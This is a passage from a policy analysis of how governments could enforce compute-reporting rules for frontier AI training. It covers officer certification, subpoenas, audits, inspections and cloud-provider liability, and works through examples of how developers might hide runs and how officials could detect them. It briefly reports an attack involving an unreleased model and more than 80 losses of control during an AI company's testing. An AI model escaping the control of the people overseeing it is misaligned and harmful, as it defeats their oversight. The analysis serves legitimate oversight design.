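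Section 906 has rarely been tested in court. Madigan's *SOX* found that only a handful of cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had reached court in its first four years. The most prominent early case was against Richard Scrushy, the founder of the hospital company HealthSouth. Several of its finance executives had pleaded guilty, but a jury acquitted Scrushy of all three dozen charges in 2005. Lawyers quoted in The New York Sun's *Making Sarbanes Charge Stick Proves Harder Than Expected* pointed to the number of charges and the 37-page verdict form. One of them said the jury would have convicted Scrushy of false certification if it had decided he knew of the fraud. The charge therefore depends on proof of knowledge, and it adds little once prosecutors have that proof.

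There is better data on section 302 of the same act, which requires a similar certification that the SEC enforces through civil cases. In *Unflexed Muscle*, Steinberg and Steinberg (2025) call enforcement against the chief executives and finance chiefs of S&P 500 companies "nearly nonexistent." Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2025) lists fewer than two dozen certification actions against chief executives and finance chiefs of companies of any size from 2020 to 2024, although the SEC brought 583 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2024 alone. Most targets ran small companies, and the SEC usually added the certification claim to a fraud case. It has never brought a case based solely on a negligent certification, even though the rule covers negligence.

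These numbers don't show whether certification works. An officer who has to sign may ask subordinates harder questions, and any violations this prevents never appear in enforcement statistics.

### Liability without knowledge

The other approach is the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which comes from food and drug law. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court held that an officer with a responsible share in a violation can be guilty of a misdemeanor without knowing of any wrongdoing. *United States v. Park* (1975) upheld the conviction of a national food chain's president over rodent contamination in its warehouses. Under *Park*, an officer who had the authority to prevent or promptly correct a violation is liable for failing to do so, unless it was "objectively impossible."

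Corporate officers have gone to prison under this kind of liability. Jack and Peter DeCoster ran an egg company whose products gave thousands of people salmonella. A federal appeals court upheld their three-month sentences 2–1 in 2016, according to Barnes & Thornburg. Three executives of Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, paid a combined $34.5 million in 2007 without admitting that they had known about the company's illegal marketing.

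*The Responsible Corporate Officer Doctrine* (Bentivoglio, Bragg and colleagues) reviewed about a decade of prosecutions under the doctrine and found that the government had mostly charged officers who allegedly knew of the violation or had ignored warning signs. The DeCosters, for example, had ignored positive salmonella tests. Gary Osborn was an exception. His pharmacy sold doses of the wrong strength that killed three patients. Prosecutors never alleged that he knew, but still sought a prison sentence. He received probation and a $100,000 fine.

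The responsible corporate officer doctrine wouldn't apply to training reports unless Congress wrote it into the law. It can't be combined with section 1001, which requires knowledge, and it is a poor fit for an operation count that depends on disputed definitions. An executive can easily recognize a violation such as rats in a food warehouse, but may not know whether machine-written training data counts toward a reported total. Congress could instead create a misdemeanor for officers who have authority over the filing and fail to set up a reasonable system for counting operations.

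Federal policy has also moved away from strict criminal liability. The May 2025 executive order *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations* disfavors criminal enforcement of regulations, especially against people who didn't know their conduct was unlawful. The National Law Review noted that the order may weaken the *Park* doctrine. But the order exempts rules related to national security or defense, which would probably include a reporting rule under the Defense Production Act. The factors in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026) include the defendant's potential gain and specialized knowledge, and both would count against a frontier developer.

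### Whether the threat of prison would work

The executive in the earlier example expected not filing to bring a $5 million bonus and an average loss of $2 million, for a net gain of $3 million. A larger fine on the company didn't change those figures, but a prison sentence would. If the executive would give up $20 million to stay out of prison, a 15% chance of going there is enough to cancel the net gain. However, officials discover only a quarter of hidden runs in this example, so courts would have to imprison the executive in 60% of discovered cases. Nothing in the record of officer certification suggests a rate close to that.

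Critics also worry that the technical standards are vague. This is a strong objection to punishing honest miscounts, but a weak one to punishing someone who saw 1.4 × 10^26 operations in the logs and reported 9 × 10^25.

An officer facing prison for a wrong number may report defensively, giving a range of 5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26 operations with ten pages of qualifications. Such a report would be accurate but nearly useless. The regulator could limit this by asking for specific facts, such as the number of chips and the dates they ran, and by accepting clearly labeled estimates.

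If the law let a company choose who signs its reports, a careful head of safety might refuse, and the job might pass to somebody who asks fewer questions. Sarbanes-Oxley avoids this by requiring the chief executive and the chief financial officer to sign, and public companies have still filled those posts for more than two decades. A training-run law could require signatures from the chief executive and the officer in charge of computing. That officer might want higher pay for the risk, but the cost would be trivial compared with a $2 billion training run.

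The most serious objection is that prosecution is rare. Long sentences tend to follow when a false filing is part of a theft. Michael Palleschi, the former head of FTE Networks, received 12 years for a scheme that included embezzlement as well as false SEC filings, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (*Former CEO Of Public Telecommunications Company Sentenced To 12 Years In Prison*). In a recent case with a much lighter penalty, prosecutors accused a chief executive of giving the SEC false certification letters about a data center's reliability and security. Under an agreement filed in January 2026, the executive must pay $1.5 million and do 150 hours of community service, according to the agency's inspector general (SEC OIG, 2026). The payment is less than the $3 million that the executive in the example expects to gain by hiding a run.

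## Subpoenas, audits and inspections

Most of the evidence that a firm hid a training run, or lied about its size, is in the firm's files. A government can obtain it by demanding documents or testimony, requiring an independent audit, or inspecting the firm's sites.

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or for testimony under oath. It suits a run that has ended, because logs and emails usually outlast the run and a witness may know how much computing it really used. But officials have to know roughly what to ask for, and the firm's own lawyers do the searching. In an audit, outside experts examine the firm's records and systems and question its staff, so they may find things that officials would not have thought to request. However, the firm usually chooses and pays them. Inspectors who enter a data center can count the chips and read their serial numbers. They learn less about what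 the chips are doing, since a chip training a model looks the same as one answering customers' questions.

If subpoenas, audits and inspections raised the probability of detection from 25% to 50%, the penalty needed to deter the example firm would fall from $800 million to $400 million.

### Checking a reported run

Suppose a developer reports that it ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, that each has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and that they reached 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

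100,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Officials can test each number against records, including those of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips.

| Reported number | Records that test it | What they can't show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 chips | Purchase orders, shipping papers, cloud contracts | Whether the chips worked on this run, or whether the firm used others elsewhere |
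| Top speed of 10^15 | The manufacturer's specifications | Which number format the run used |
| 40% of top speed | Logs of tokens processed per second, chip performance counters | Whether someone altered the logs |
| 90 days | Scheduler logs | Jobs that staff mislabeled or deleted |
| 90 days | Power and cloud bills | What the chips were computing |

The number format matters because many chips work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If the developer quoted the 16-bit speed but trained in 8-bit at 40% of the 8-bit speed, the true total is 6.2 × 10^26 operations.

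Power bills are a rough check. If each of a site's 100,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts and uses about 300,000 megawatt-hours in 90 days. A bill of that size shows that the chips were busy, but serving customers or training three smaller models would produce much the same bill. A cloud bill for 216 million chip-hours has the same limitation.

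The records are more useful together. Suppose the developer had instead reported 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the usual threshold. It would have had to run those chips at less than 12% of their top speed for 90 days, or at 40% for only 26 days. If the site drew a steady 140 megawatts for all 90 days, the chips weren't idle for the other 64, and the developer would have to explain what they were doing. If they were serving customers, the developer should have usage records and invoices.

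Officials can also estimate the total from the model's design. A model with 2 trillion weights and 26 trillion tokens of training text needs about 6 × 2 × 10^12 × 2.6 × 10^13 operations, which again comes to 3.1 × 10^26. Officials can get the number of weights from the saved model and the number of tokens from the training logs. To hide the true total, a developer would have to falsify both sets of records consistently.

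Purchase records are sometimes enough to clear a firm. Even at top speed, 10,000 of these chips could do only 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. But officials would need to be sure that the firm had no other chips, including any that a subsidiary bought or rented.

Developers write their own scheduler logs, so records from chip makers, power companies and cloud providers are a valuable check on those logs, if the companies have kept them. Officials can subpoena these companies directly. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no Fourth Amendment right to block a subpoena for the bank's records. A developer probably could not use the Fourth Amendment to block a subpoena for its power bills either.

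### What a subpoena can demand

Courts readily enforce subpoenas from government agencies. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Labor Department had demanded records from newspaper publishers to find out whether federal wage law covered them and whether they had broken it. The Supreme Court rejected the publishers' argument that the government first had to prove the law applied. An agency needs a lawful purpose, and its demand must be reasonable in scope and seek documents relevant to that purpose. A developer therefore couldn't refuse a subpoena just by asserting that its run stayed below 10^26 operations, since officials would be trying to find out whether it had.

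*United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) concerned a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) order that required salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier court decree. The Supreme Court held that an agency can investigate without evidence of a violation, either because it suspects one or because it wants to be sure there isn't one. An AI regulator with this power could check a few reports at random each year.

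Judges will refuse to enforce a subpoena that an agency issues to harass a company or to pressure it in another dispute, as the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Powell* (1964). They may also narrow one that is too broad. After the attack on Hugging Face, the Alabama Attorney General's Office made 16 requests to OpenAI in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), which the state announced in August. One request is for "all materials" about an unreleased model involved in the attack, which, read literally, would include the model's weights, its training data and every engineer's messages about it. Another is only for documents "sufficient to ascertain" the harm, which is much harder to resist. A regulator that wanted to check a training run could similarly request documents sufficient to show the operations used at each stage.

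Other terms of the Alabama subpoena would help investigators look into a hidden training run. OpenAI must preserve relevant documents and, if any no longer exist, identify who destroyed them, when and why. It must also list anything it withholds as legally privileged and supply an affidavit of compliance. The state also asks for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety of model testing. Those employees could be excellent witnesses, but the request makes OpenAI compile a list of its internal critics.

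A corporation can't withhold its logs because they would incriminate it, though an executive can refuse to give testimony that would incriminate them personally. Attorney-client privilege protects a lawyer's advice about whether to report a run but not the operation count itself, so a firm can't shield its logs by sending them to a lawyer.

The main weakness of subpoenas is delay. An agency normally can't punish a company for refusing one and has to ask a court to order compliance. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order. This protects companies from unreasonable demands, but gives a firm with good lawyers weeks or months to finish a run or release a model.

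### The FTC's demands to AI companies

The FTC sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14, 2026. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received such demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

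Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the FTC's focus on the company appeared to confirm this. To defeat a demand on that ground, though, Anthropic would need evidence that the agency was acting for an improper purpose, not just that it was paying the company close attention.

The FTC's demands rest on its power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers, so they are a poor substitute for an AI regulator's own subpoenas. If a company advertises that it tests every model in a secure environment, the FTC can ask for records of those tests. It would have more trouble justifying a demand for the size of a training run that no customer knew about. The company would argue that the size is irrelevant to consumer protection, and the FTC would have to connect it to something the company had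 told the public. A reporting law should therefore give its regulator express power to demand compute records.

### California's dispute with OpenAI

California's attorney general served a subpoena on OpenAI on September 30, 2026, according to Xinhua. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), from the attorney general's office, describes the subpoena as part of a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the state wanted more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

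California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI 47 days later, partly over its response to the state's subpoenas. He alleges that the company answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that gave only general descriptions of selected incidents. He also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

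OpenAI's statement to Boone about engaging constructively with Bonta's office didn't address the allegation about the documents. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also said in June that it was cooperating with a separate investigation by a coalition of states.

This dispute is hard to judge without the letters between the two sides' lawyers. Large companies often hand over documents in stages and negotiate the scope of each request, and 47 days isn't long for a broad one. OpenAI may also have had good reasons for some redactions, such as protecting details of unfixed security flaws. But the company had already counted more than 80 losses of control during testing, and listing the date, model and affected systems for each one shouldn't take 47 days.

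The investigation did at least reveal that number. Bonta's lawsuit gives the state another way to get documents, because each side can demand evidence from the other and a judge can punish a refusal. But the evidence has to relate to the state's claims, which concern safety testing and public statements rather than the size of training runs.

Even a letter can help preserve evidence. In August, 15 state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter demanding that it keep all documents, data and communications related to the attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. The letter lacks the force of a subpoena, but a company that deleted logs after receiving it would find it hard to argue that the deletion was routine.

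### When officials need a warrant

A business can usually insist on a warrant before officials enter its private areas. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the owner of an electrical and plumbing company in Idaho refused to let a workplace safety inspector into its back rooms. The Supreme Court held 5–3 that the inspector needed a warrant, even though federal law appeared to allow the inspection without one. The inspector could get a warrant by showing a judge that a neutral plan had selected the business for inspection, without evidence that the company had broken the law. An AI regulator could meet this standard with a plan to visit every very large computing cluster every two years.

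Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search 6–3 and set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, inspections without warrants must be necessary to serve that interest, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

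The Court narrowed this exception in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It voted 5–4 to strike down a city rule that made hotels show police their guest registers on demand, because the rule gave hotel owners no chance to have a neutral official review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority noted that the Court had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify, because running one poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

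The government would have a respectable argument that AI data centers are a fifth closely regulated industry if Congress found that frontier training could cause mass deaths, and required licenses, detailed records and regular inspections. A developer would point out that data centers have no decades-long history of close regulation, but that isn't decisive. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a mining case, the Court remarked that it would be absurd to exempt new and dangerous industries such as nuclear power just because their regulation was recent.

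But most data centers also host email, hospital records and shopping sites, and these are no more dangerous than hotels. An exception for every building with enough chips would expose thousands of unrelated customers to searches. The government would also struggle to show that it needs to inspect without warrants, because a firm can't move 100,000 chips overnight. Logs can be deleted in minutes, but a judge can issue a warrant without telling the firm in advance. Ordinary data centers therefore probably wouldn't qualify for the exception, though a site built only for frontier training might. Congress would gain little by authorizing inspections without warrants, because it could give the regulator a quick warrant procedure instead.

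Officials don't need a warrant to look at a data center from above. In *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to photograph a chemical plant from an airplane after the company had refused an inspection. Pictures of cooling equipment and power lines could help find an undeclared cluster, though they can't show what it is computing.

### Powers that already exist

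Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president require reports, issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Officials must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and make sure no other agency already has adequate data. The section doesn't mention warrants, but under *Barlow's*, officials would probably need one to enter a data center without consent.

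BIS, the export-control agency, already helps run inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention by accompanying international inspectors to American chemical plants. If a plant's owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative warrant. If another country has requested the inspection because it suspects a violation, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. For plants that make the treaty's least restricted listed chemicals, inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice and normally stay no more than 24 hours. The penalty for unlawfully refusing entry is up to $25,000 per violation before inflation adjustments.

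This arrangement shows that American companies can accept foreign inspectors in buildings that contain trade secrets. It is less useful as a guide to detecting past violations. Inspectors can test pipes and soil for traces of a chemical, but a finished training run leaves only records and the model. Five days' notice would leave plenty of time to alter the records.

In the European Union, Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. If the material is insufficient, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk, Article 92 lets it test the model through an online connection or other technical means, including access to source code. It may appoint independent experts to do the testing. Testing is a good way to find dangerous abilities, but it can't establish how many operations went into training. Neither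 article lets officials raid an office, which the Commission can do in competition cases.

### The FRONTIER Act's outside examiners

The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives relies on two kinds of outside examiner, whom developers would have to hire. It doesn't give the Under Secretary who would oversee developers any power to issue subpoenas or enter a site.

A large frontier developer hires an auditor each year to check whether it has followed its own safety framework. The auditor is entitled to prompt access to the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, but it doesn't have to verify operation counts. Because the framework must apply to every frontier model, a careful auditor would still ask for a complete list of models, and might discover a hidden run if the list didn't match the computing budget.

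A licensed outside verifier assesses a very large developer's safety work, including its work on models used only internally. The developer can impose security rules on the verifier, but they must be "narrowly tailored," and the verifier's report must describe any serious limits on its access. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't edit it first. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

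These powers might work almost as well as a subpoena for the example firm, but they are weaker for smaller developers. A laboratory in the lowest tier has no auditor or verifier, so if it hid an incident, the Attorney General might have to sue before getting any of its documents.

A verifier may refer violations to the Attorney General, but the bill mentions only violations of its verification section, and failing to file an incident report violates a different section. The verifier could still describe that failure in a report to the Under Secretary, but Congress would do better to require a referral for any violation.

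### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under the House bill, a developer and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported in 2013 that auditors chosen and paid by the factories they inspected often recorded pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors' reports became much more accurate, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditors chosen and paid by AI developers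 would have the same financial incentive, although an AI safety program is harder to judge than smoke is to measure.

Congress could copy this system by having the Under Secretary assign auditors and pay them from fees charged to developers. It would be hard to find enough auditors, because few people understand frontier training well enough to audit it, and many of those who do have worked for these developers or hope to.

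Verifiers have stronger reasons to be strict because they need a license, and the Under Secretary must revoke it if a model they approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards. The only exception is if they had identified the problem and proposed an adequate solution that the developer didn't carry out. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Few would take the job without some protection, but this much leaves the threat of losing the license as their main incentive to be strict.

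### Protecting trade secrets

Training logs can reveal a model's size, its mix of data and the methods that made it efficient, all of which competitors would like to know. A company can't refuse a subpoena just because the documents contain trade secrets, but a court can restrict who sees them and how officials store them.

The House bill exempts verifiers' reports and supporting materials from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. The bill has no similar exemption for incident reports, quarterly risk summaries or annual audits, so developers would have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information. State attorneys general who opt in also receive verifiers' reports, and the bill doesn't exempt those copies from state public-records laws. If 30 states opted in, 30 more offices would hold the same secrets, and some of those offices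 would be much easier to hack than the Commerce Department.

A developer could send the regulator a cryptographic hash of each day's logs, a short code that changes if anyone later alters the file. The regulator wouldn't need to hold the logs, and the hash reveals nothing about the model. If investigators obtain the logs two years later, they can recalculate the hash and see whether it matches. This check wouldn't detect a log that was false from the start or one that the developer never created.

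### Making obstruction expensive

A firm may prefer the penalty for obstruction to the penalty for what its documents would reveal. Under the FTC Act, a person who disobeys a court order to comply with the agency's demand can be fined between $1,000 and $5,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. Someone who corruptly obstructs a pending federal agency proceeding faces up to five years in prison, but prosecutors must prove corrupt intent.

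Judges can also impose daily fines for contempt. In 2022, a New York judge fined Donald Trump $10,000 a day for failing to comply with a subpoena from the state's attorney general, and the total reached $110,000. The example firm takes in that much in about a minute. A judge can set a much larger fine for a richer company, and should if each day of delay is worth millions of dollars to it.

The House bill would allow penalties of up to $1 million a day against a developer that denied access to its auditor or verifier. But the penalty clause for the verification section doesn't cover the duties to keep the materials behind each assessment and show them to federal officials on request. It instead includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general opt in, which imposes no duties on developers, so the drafters may have cited the wrong subsections. The Attorney General could still seek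 an injunction, but a firm that had already destroyed the materials couldn't comply with it.

Congress could reduce the reward for destroying evidence by letting courts presume that a developer's chips ran at top speed for the whole period if it can't produce the logs that the law requires it to keep. For the cluster of 100,000 chips, that would mean 7.8 × 10^26 operations. An honest developer that had lost its logs in a fire could rebut the presumption with power bills, customer records or the saved model.

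## Dividing liability between cloud providers and developers

Many developers rent chips from a cloud provider, a company that sells computing power from its own data centers. When a developer hides a training run on rented chips, the provider's billing records could expose it. Lawmakers have to decide whether providers must report what those records show, and what penalty they should face if they don't.

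### What each company knows

The developer knows the run's total operations, including any work on its own chips or at other providers, and knows the most about what the model can do. The provider knows how many chips it supplied, how long they ran, how much power they drew and who paid, but it doesn't normally see the model or the training data. Second-by-second power readings, unlike a monthly bill, can often distinguish training from serving a model to customers, because the chips in a large training run work in sync and their power use rises and falls together.

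The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply. For training runs, who that is depends on which figure the government wants. The developer can look up its total operations in minutes, while a provider would have to ask or guess. The provider can take chip-hours straight from its invoices, and has less reason than the developer to falsify them.

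### Four ways to divide liability

If only the developer is liable, the duty rests with the company that knows the training run's total compute. But the provider has no reason to question a customer that pays it hundreds of millions of dollars, and its records help officials only if they already suspect a violation and subpoena the records.

If only the provider is liable, officials have fewer companies to watch. But the developer can lie to its provider without breaking the reporting law, and a training run in the developer's own data center falls outside the law.

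Under separate duties, each company is liable for its own report. The developer reports the run, the provider reports the customer and the chip-hours, and the regulator compares them. If providers' reports exposed 60% of the hidden runs that officials would otherwise miss, the example firm's detection probability would rise from 25% to 70%. The penalty needed to deter it would fall from $800 million to about $286 million.

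Under joint liability, the government can collect the whole fine from either company. This helps when the developer has no money, but a provider that could owe $800 million for a customer's lie will demand a large deposit or turn young companies away. The provider also has a reason to keep quiet about any old violation it discovers, since reporting the customer would make the provider liable for the same fine.

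A smaller penalty can deter a provider, because the provider gains less from concealment than the developer does. Suppose a provider expects $400 million in profit from the example firm's $2 billion run and sees a 10% chance of losing that business if it reports the run. Staying silent is then worth $40 million to the provider. With a 25% chance of detection, a $160 million penalty is enough to deter it, a fifth of the penalty needed to deter the developer.

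Reinier Kraakman set out the theory of gatekeeper liability in *Gatekeepers* (1986). A gatekeeper is an outsider who can stop misconduct by refusing to cooperate, as an auditor can by refusing to approve a company's accounts. Kraakman argued that penalizing gatekeepers makes sense when workable penalties don't deter the wrongdoer and gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to step in. The gatekeepers must also be able to prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer tries other gatekeepers, and to detect it at a reasonable cost.

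Cloud providers meet most of these conditions. A $1 million fine won't deter a large developer with something to hide, providers gain little by reporting their best customers, and few customers rent enough chips to need checking. Providers fall short mainly because a developer can avoid them by building its own data center or renting abroad. Filing reports doesn't by itself make a provider a gatekeeper in Kraakman's sense, but having to withhold its chips until the developer proves that it has filed would.

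### What lawmakers have proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (January 2024) proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report within 15 days when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have covered an American developer's own training runs. The agency published a separate proposal for developers that September.

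The provider's report would have included the run's estimated number of operations, its dates, the type of chip and the security of the model weights. Invoices don't contain most of that, so the provider would have had to ask its customer.

The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, before inflation adjustments, or twice the value of the transaction. A training run on rented computing has a contract price, unlike a run on a developer's own chips, so a provider that failed to report a run on $125 million of rented computing could have owed up to $250 million.

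Revoking the 2023 order left in place a 2021 order that had called for the identity checks. In March 2025, the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as unfinished. BIS has apparently never completed it.

SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, would have covered American customers too. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer renting enough computing to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down that customer's work. The bill set a separate penalty for operators instead of the percentage of compute cost it used for developers.

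Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616) in the U.S. Senate two weeks before the congressional term ended, and it lapsed. It would have required owners of very large data centers to report their locations, chip sellers and cloud providers to check foreign customers, and developers to follow safety and security standards. In AGORA's copy of the bill, Section 9 sets the same maximum fine of $1 million a day for all of them and doesn't require proof of fault, so an owner who forgot to report an address could have been fined as much as a developer that ignored every security standard.

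S. 5616 covered only data centers capable of 10^20 operations a second, which takes 100,000 chips that each peak at 10^15 operations a second. It would not have covered a data center with the 29,000 chips in an earlier example, even though they can finish a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The bill also covered only models that people in the United States could use, so a developer could have avoided it by keeping a model internal.

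The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, imposes its reporting penalties on developers. A cloud provider that only rents out chips could report an incident through the bill's confidential channel for the public, but would face no penalty for not reporting. A cloud company that trains a frontier model for a customer might be liable, because the bill defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained" such a model.

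### A run split between two providers

A developer needs 1.2 × 10^26 operations for a training run and buys half from each of two cloud providers. It trains on the first provider's chips for 100 days, then moves the weights to the second and trains for another 100. If each chip can do at most 10^15 operations a second and averages 40% of that, each provider supplies about 17,400 chips, or 42 million chip-hours. At $3 a chip-hour, each earns $125 million. Each provider's chips do 6 × 10^25 operations, so neither provider sees the run pass 10^26.

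| Who is liable for a missing report | Developer | Each provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer only | Violates the law | Owes nothing |
| Provider only, for runs above 10^26 on its own chips | Owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Separate duties, with providers reporting large rentals | Violates the law | Violates the law only if it doesn't report its own rental |
| Joint liability, without proof of knowledge | Violates the law | Can owe the whole fine for a total it never saw |

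The best fix is to base reporting on how many operations a customer's rented chips could have performed at top speed, which each provider can calculate, rather than on how many the customer performed. In this case the figure is 1.5 × 10^26 for each provider, so a duty to report any customer whose chips could have passed 10^26 would catch both halves. The developer could escape by using four providers, since each one's chips could then do at most 7.5 × 10^25. If providers had to report anything above 2 × 10^25, or about 5.6 million chip-hours, the developer would need at least 15 providers. Each extra provider means another contract, another transfer of the weights and more potential witnesses.

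In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began adding up computing across sites for a different purpose, export licensing. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires licenses to export advanced chips to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The threshold applies to one site or to "linked data centers," which share resources and balance their workloads as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

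That threshold equals about 750 chips that each reach 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Each provider in the example would far exceed it alone. But a developer that divided a small run between two unrelated clouds, one after the other, could probably argue that the sites weren't linked. A training-run law should add up each customer's computing across all data centers, whether or not they are linked.

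### Resellers, shell companies and private data centers

Adding up the providers' reports by customer works only if they name the same customer. Suppose the first provider rents its 17,400 chips to a reseller that claims to have 40 small clients, when one developer is using all the chips. The reseller can identify the developer most easily, so it should have to file the report. The January 2024 proposal treated American resellers as providers in their own right. It also required providers to drop a foreign reseller within 30 days of receiving evidence that the reseller wasn't checking its customers. The original provider should still be liable if it ignored obvious signs, such as 40 supposed clients whose chips all work in step.

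The developer could instead create two shell companies, one for each provider. The names wouldn't match, so the providers would have to find out who was behind them. The 2024 proposal counted anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or exercised "substantial control" over it as a beneficial owner. Five founders with 20% each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to ask who gives the company its instructions. The provider should ask this anyway if a company founded last month can prepay $125 million.

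If a developer trains a model in its own data center, there is no cloud provider to report the training run. Google and Meta train largely in their own data centers, so for these firms the chip maker's sales records would have to take the place of a cloud provider's billing records. The 2024 proposal made a company that trains a model on equipment in someone else's building responsible for the report, not the landlord.

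### What a provider must know to be liable

Strict liability is reasonable for facts on the provider's invoices. A provider that bills a customer for 42 million chip-hours has no good excuse for not reporting them. Strict liability is harder to justify for the customer's total compute, because the provider depends on what the customer tells it.

The 2024 proposal would have required a report when a provider had "knowledge" of a run. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have inferred knowledge from a provider's "willful avoidance of facts," but in explaining the penalties it also mentioned transactions that a provider "should know" about, which sounds closer to negligence. In the split run, supplying 6 × 10^25 operations wouldn't by itself show that the first provider knew the total. An email from the developer asking for help moving a half-trained model to another cloud would be much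 stronger evidence.

A safe harbor protects a company from liability if it has taken certain steps, even if its customer breaks the law. A provider might qualify by verifying the customer and its owners, getting a signed statement that the customer has met its own reporting duty, and reporting the chip-hours. It should lose the protection if it had facts that contradicted the statement, because otherwise it could avoid liability by collecting a form it knew was false.

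Providers will also try to shift fines to their customers by contract. Suppose a provider owes $100 million for not reporting a rental, and its contract makes the customer reimburse it. If the customer is rich, the provider loses almost nothing and has little reason to check. If the customer is a shell company with $1 million, the provider bears the other $99 million, so it has reason to check before it signs. These clauses weaken the provider's incentive most with the richest customers, which can afford the largest hidden runs. Congress could ban reimbursement for a provider's own failure to report, while still letting providers recover losses that a customer's lies caused.

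### How banks have done as gatekeepers

American banks have had similar duties for decades. They must verify customers' identities, report cash transactions above $10,000 and report suspicious activity. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offenses and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts between 2019 and 2023. According to prosecutors, the bank's automated system had failed to monitor 92% of transactions by value over six years, about $18.3 trillion, while managers held down the compliance budget.

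Regulators had already fined TD $37.5 million in 2013 for failing to report suspicious activity, which evidently wasn't enough to prevent later violations. A cloud provider would also be tempted to save money on checks that might drive away customers, so a token fine probably wouldn't deter it either. TD's 2024 penalty was about four and a half times the laundered sum, but one case can't show whether a penalty that size made other banks more careful.

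Banks also report too much, as firms facing large penalties tend to. Financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. The Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, surveyed 19 banks in 2018 and found that a median of 4% of their reports led law enforcement to follow up with the bank. That figure understates the reports' value, since investigators also search them without contacting the bank. Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that higher fines can make these reports less informative, because banks stop separating serious suspicions from trivial ones.

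The January 2024 proposal could have had the same effect on cloud providers, because it covered rentals that "could result in" training a large model. At 40% of top speed, 8,000 chips can do 10^26 operations in a year, so a cautious provider might have reported a foreign customer that rented that many only to run a chatbot.

A fixed threshold in chip-hours would still produce reports about chatbots, but few enough to manage. If 200 customers passed 5.6 million chip-hours in a year, officials could read every report. They would have to raise the threshold as large rentals became common. The $10,000 threshold for cash reports was about 50 years old by fiscal 2023, when banks and other businesses filed about 20.8 million such reports.

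### Providers' objections

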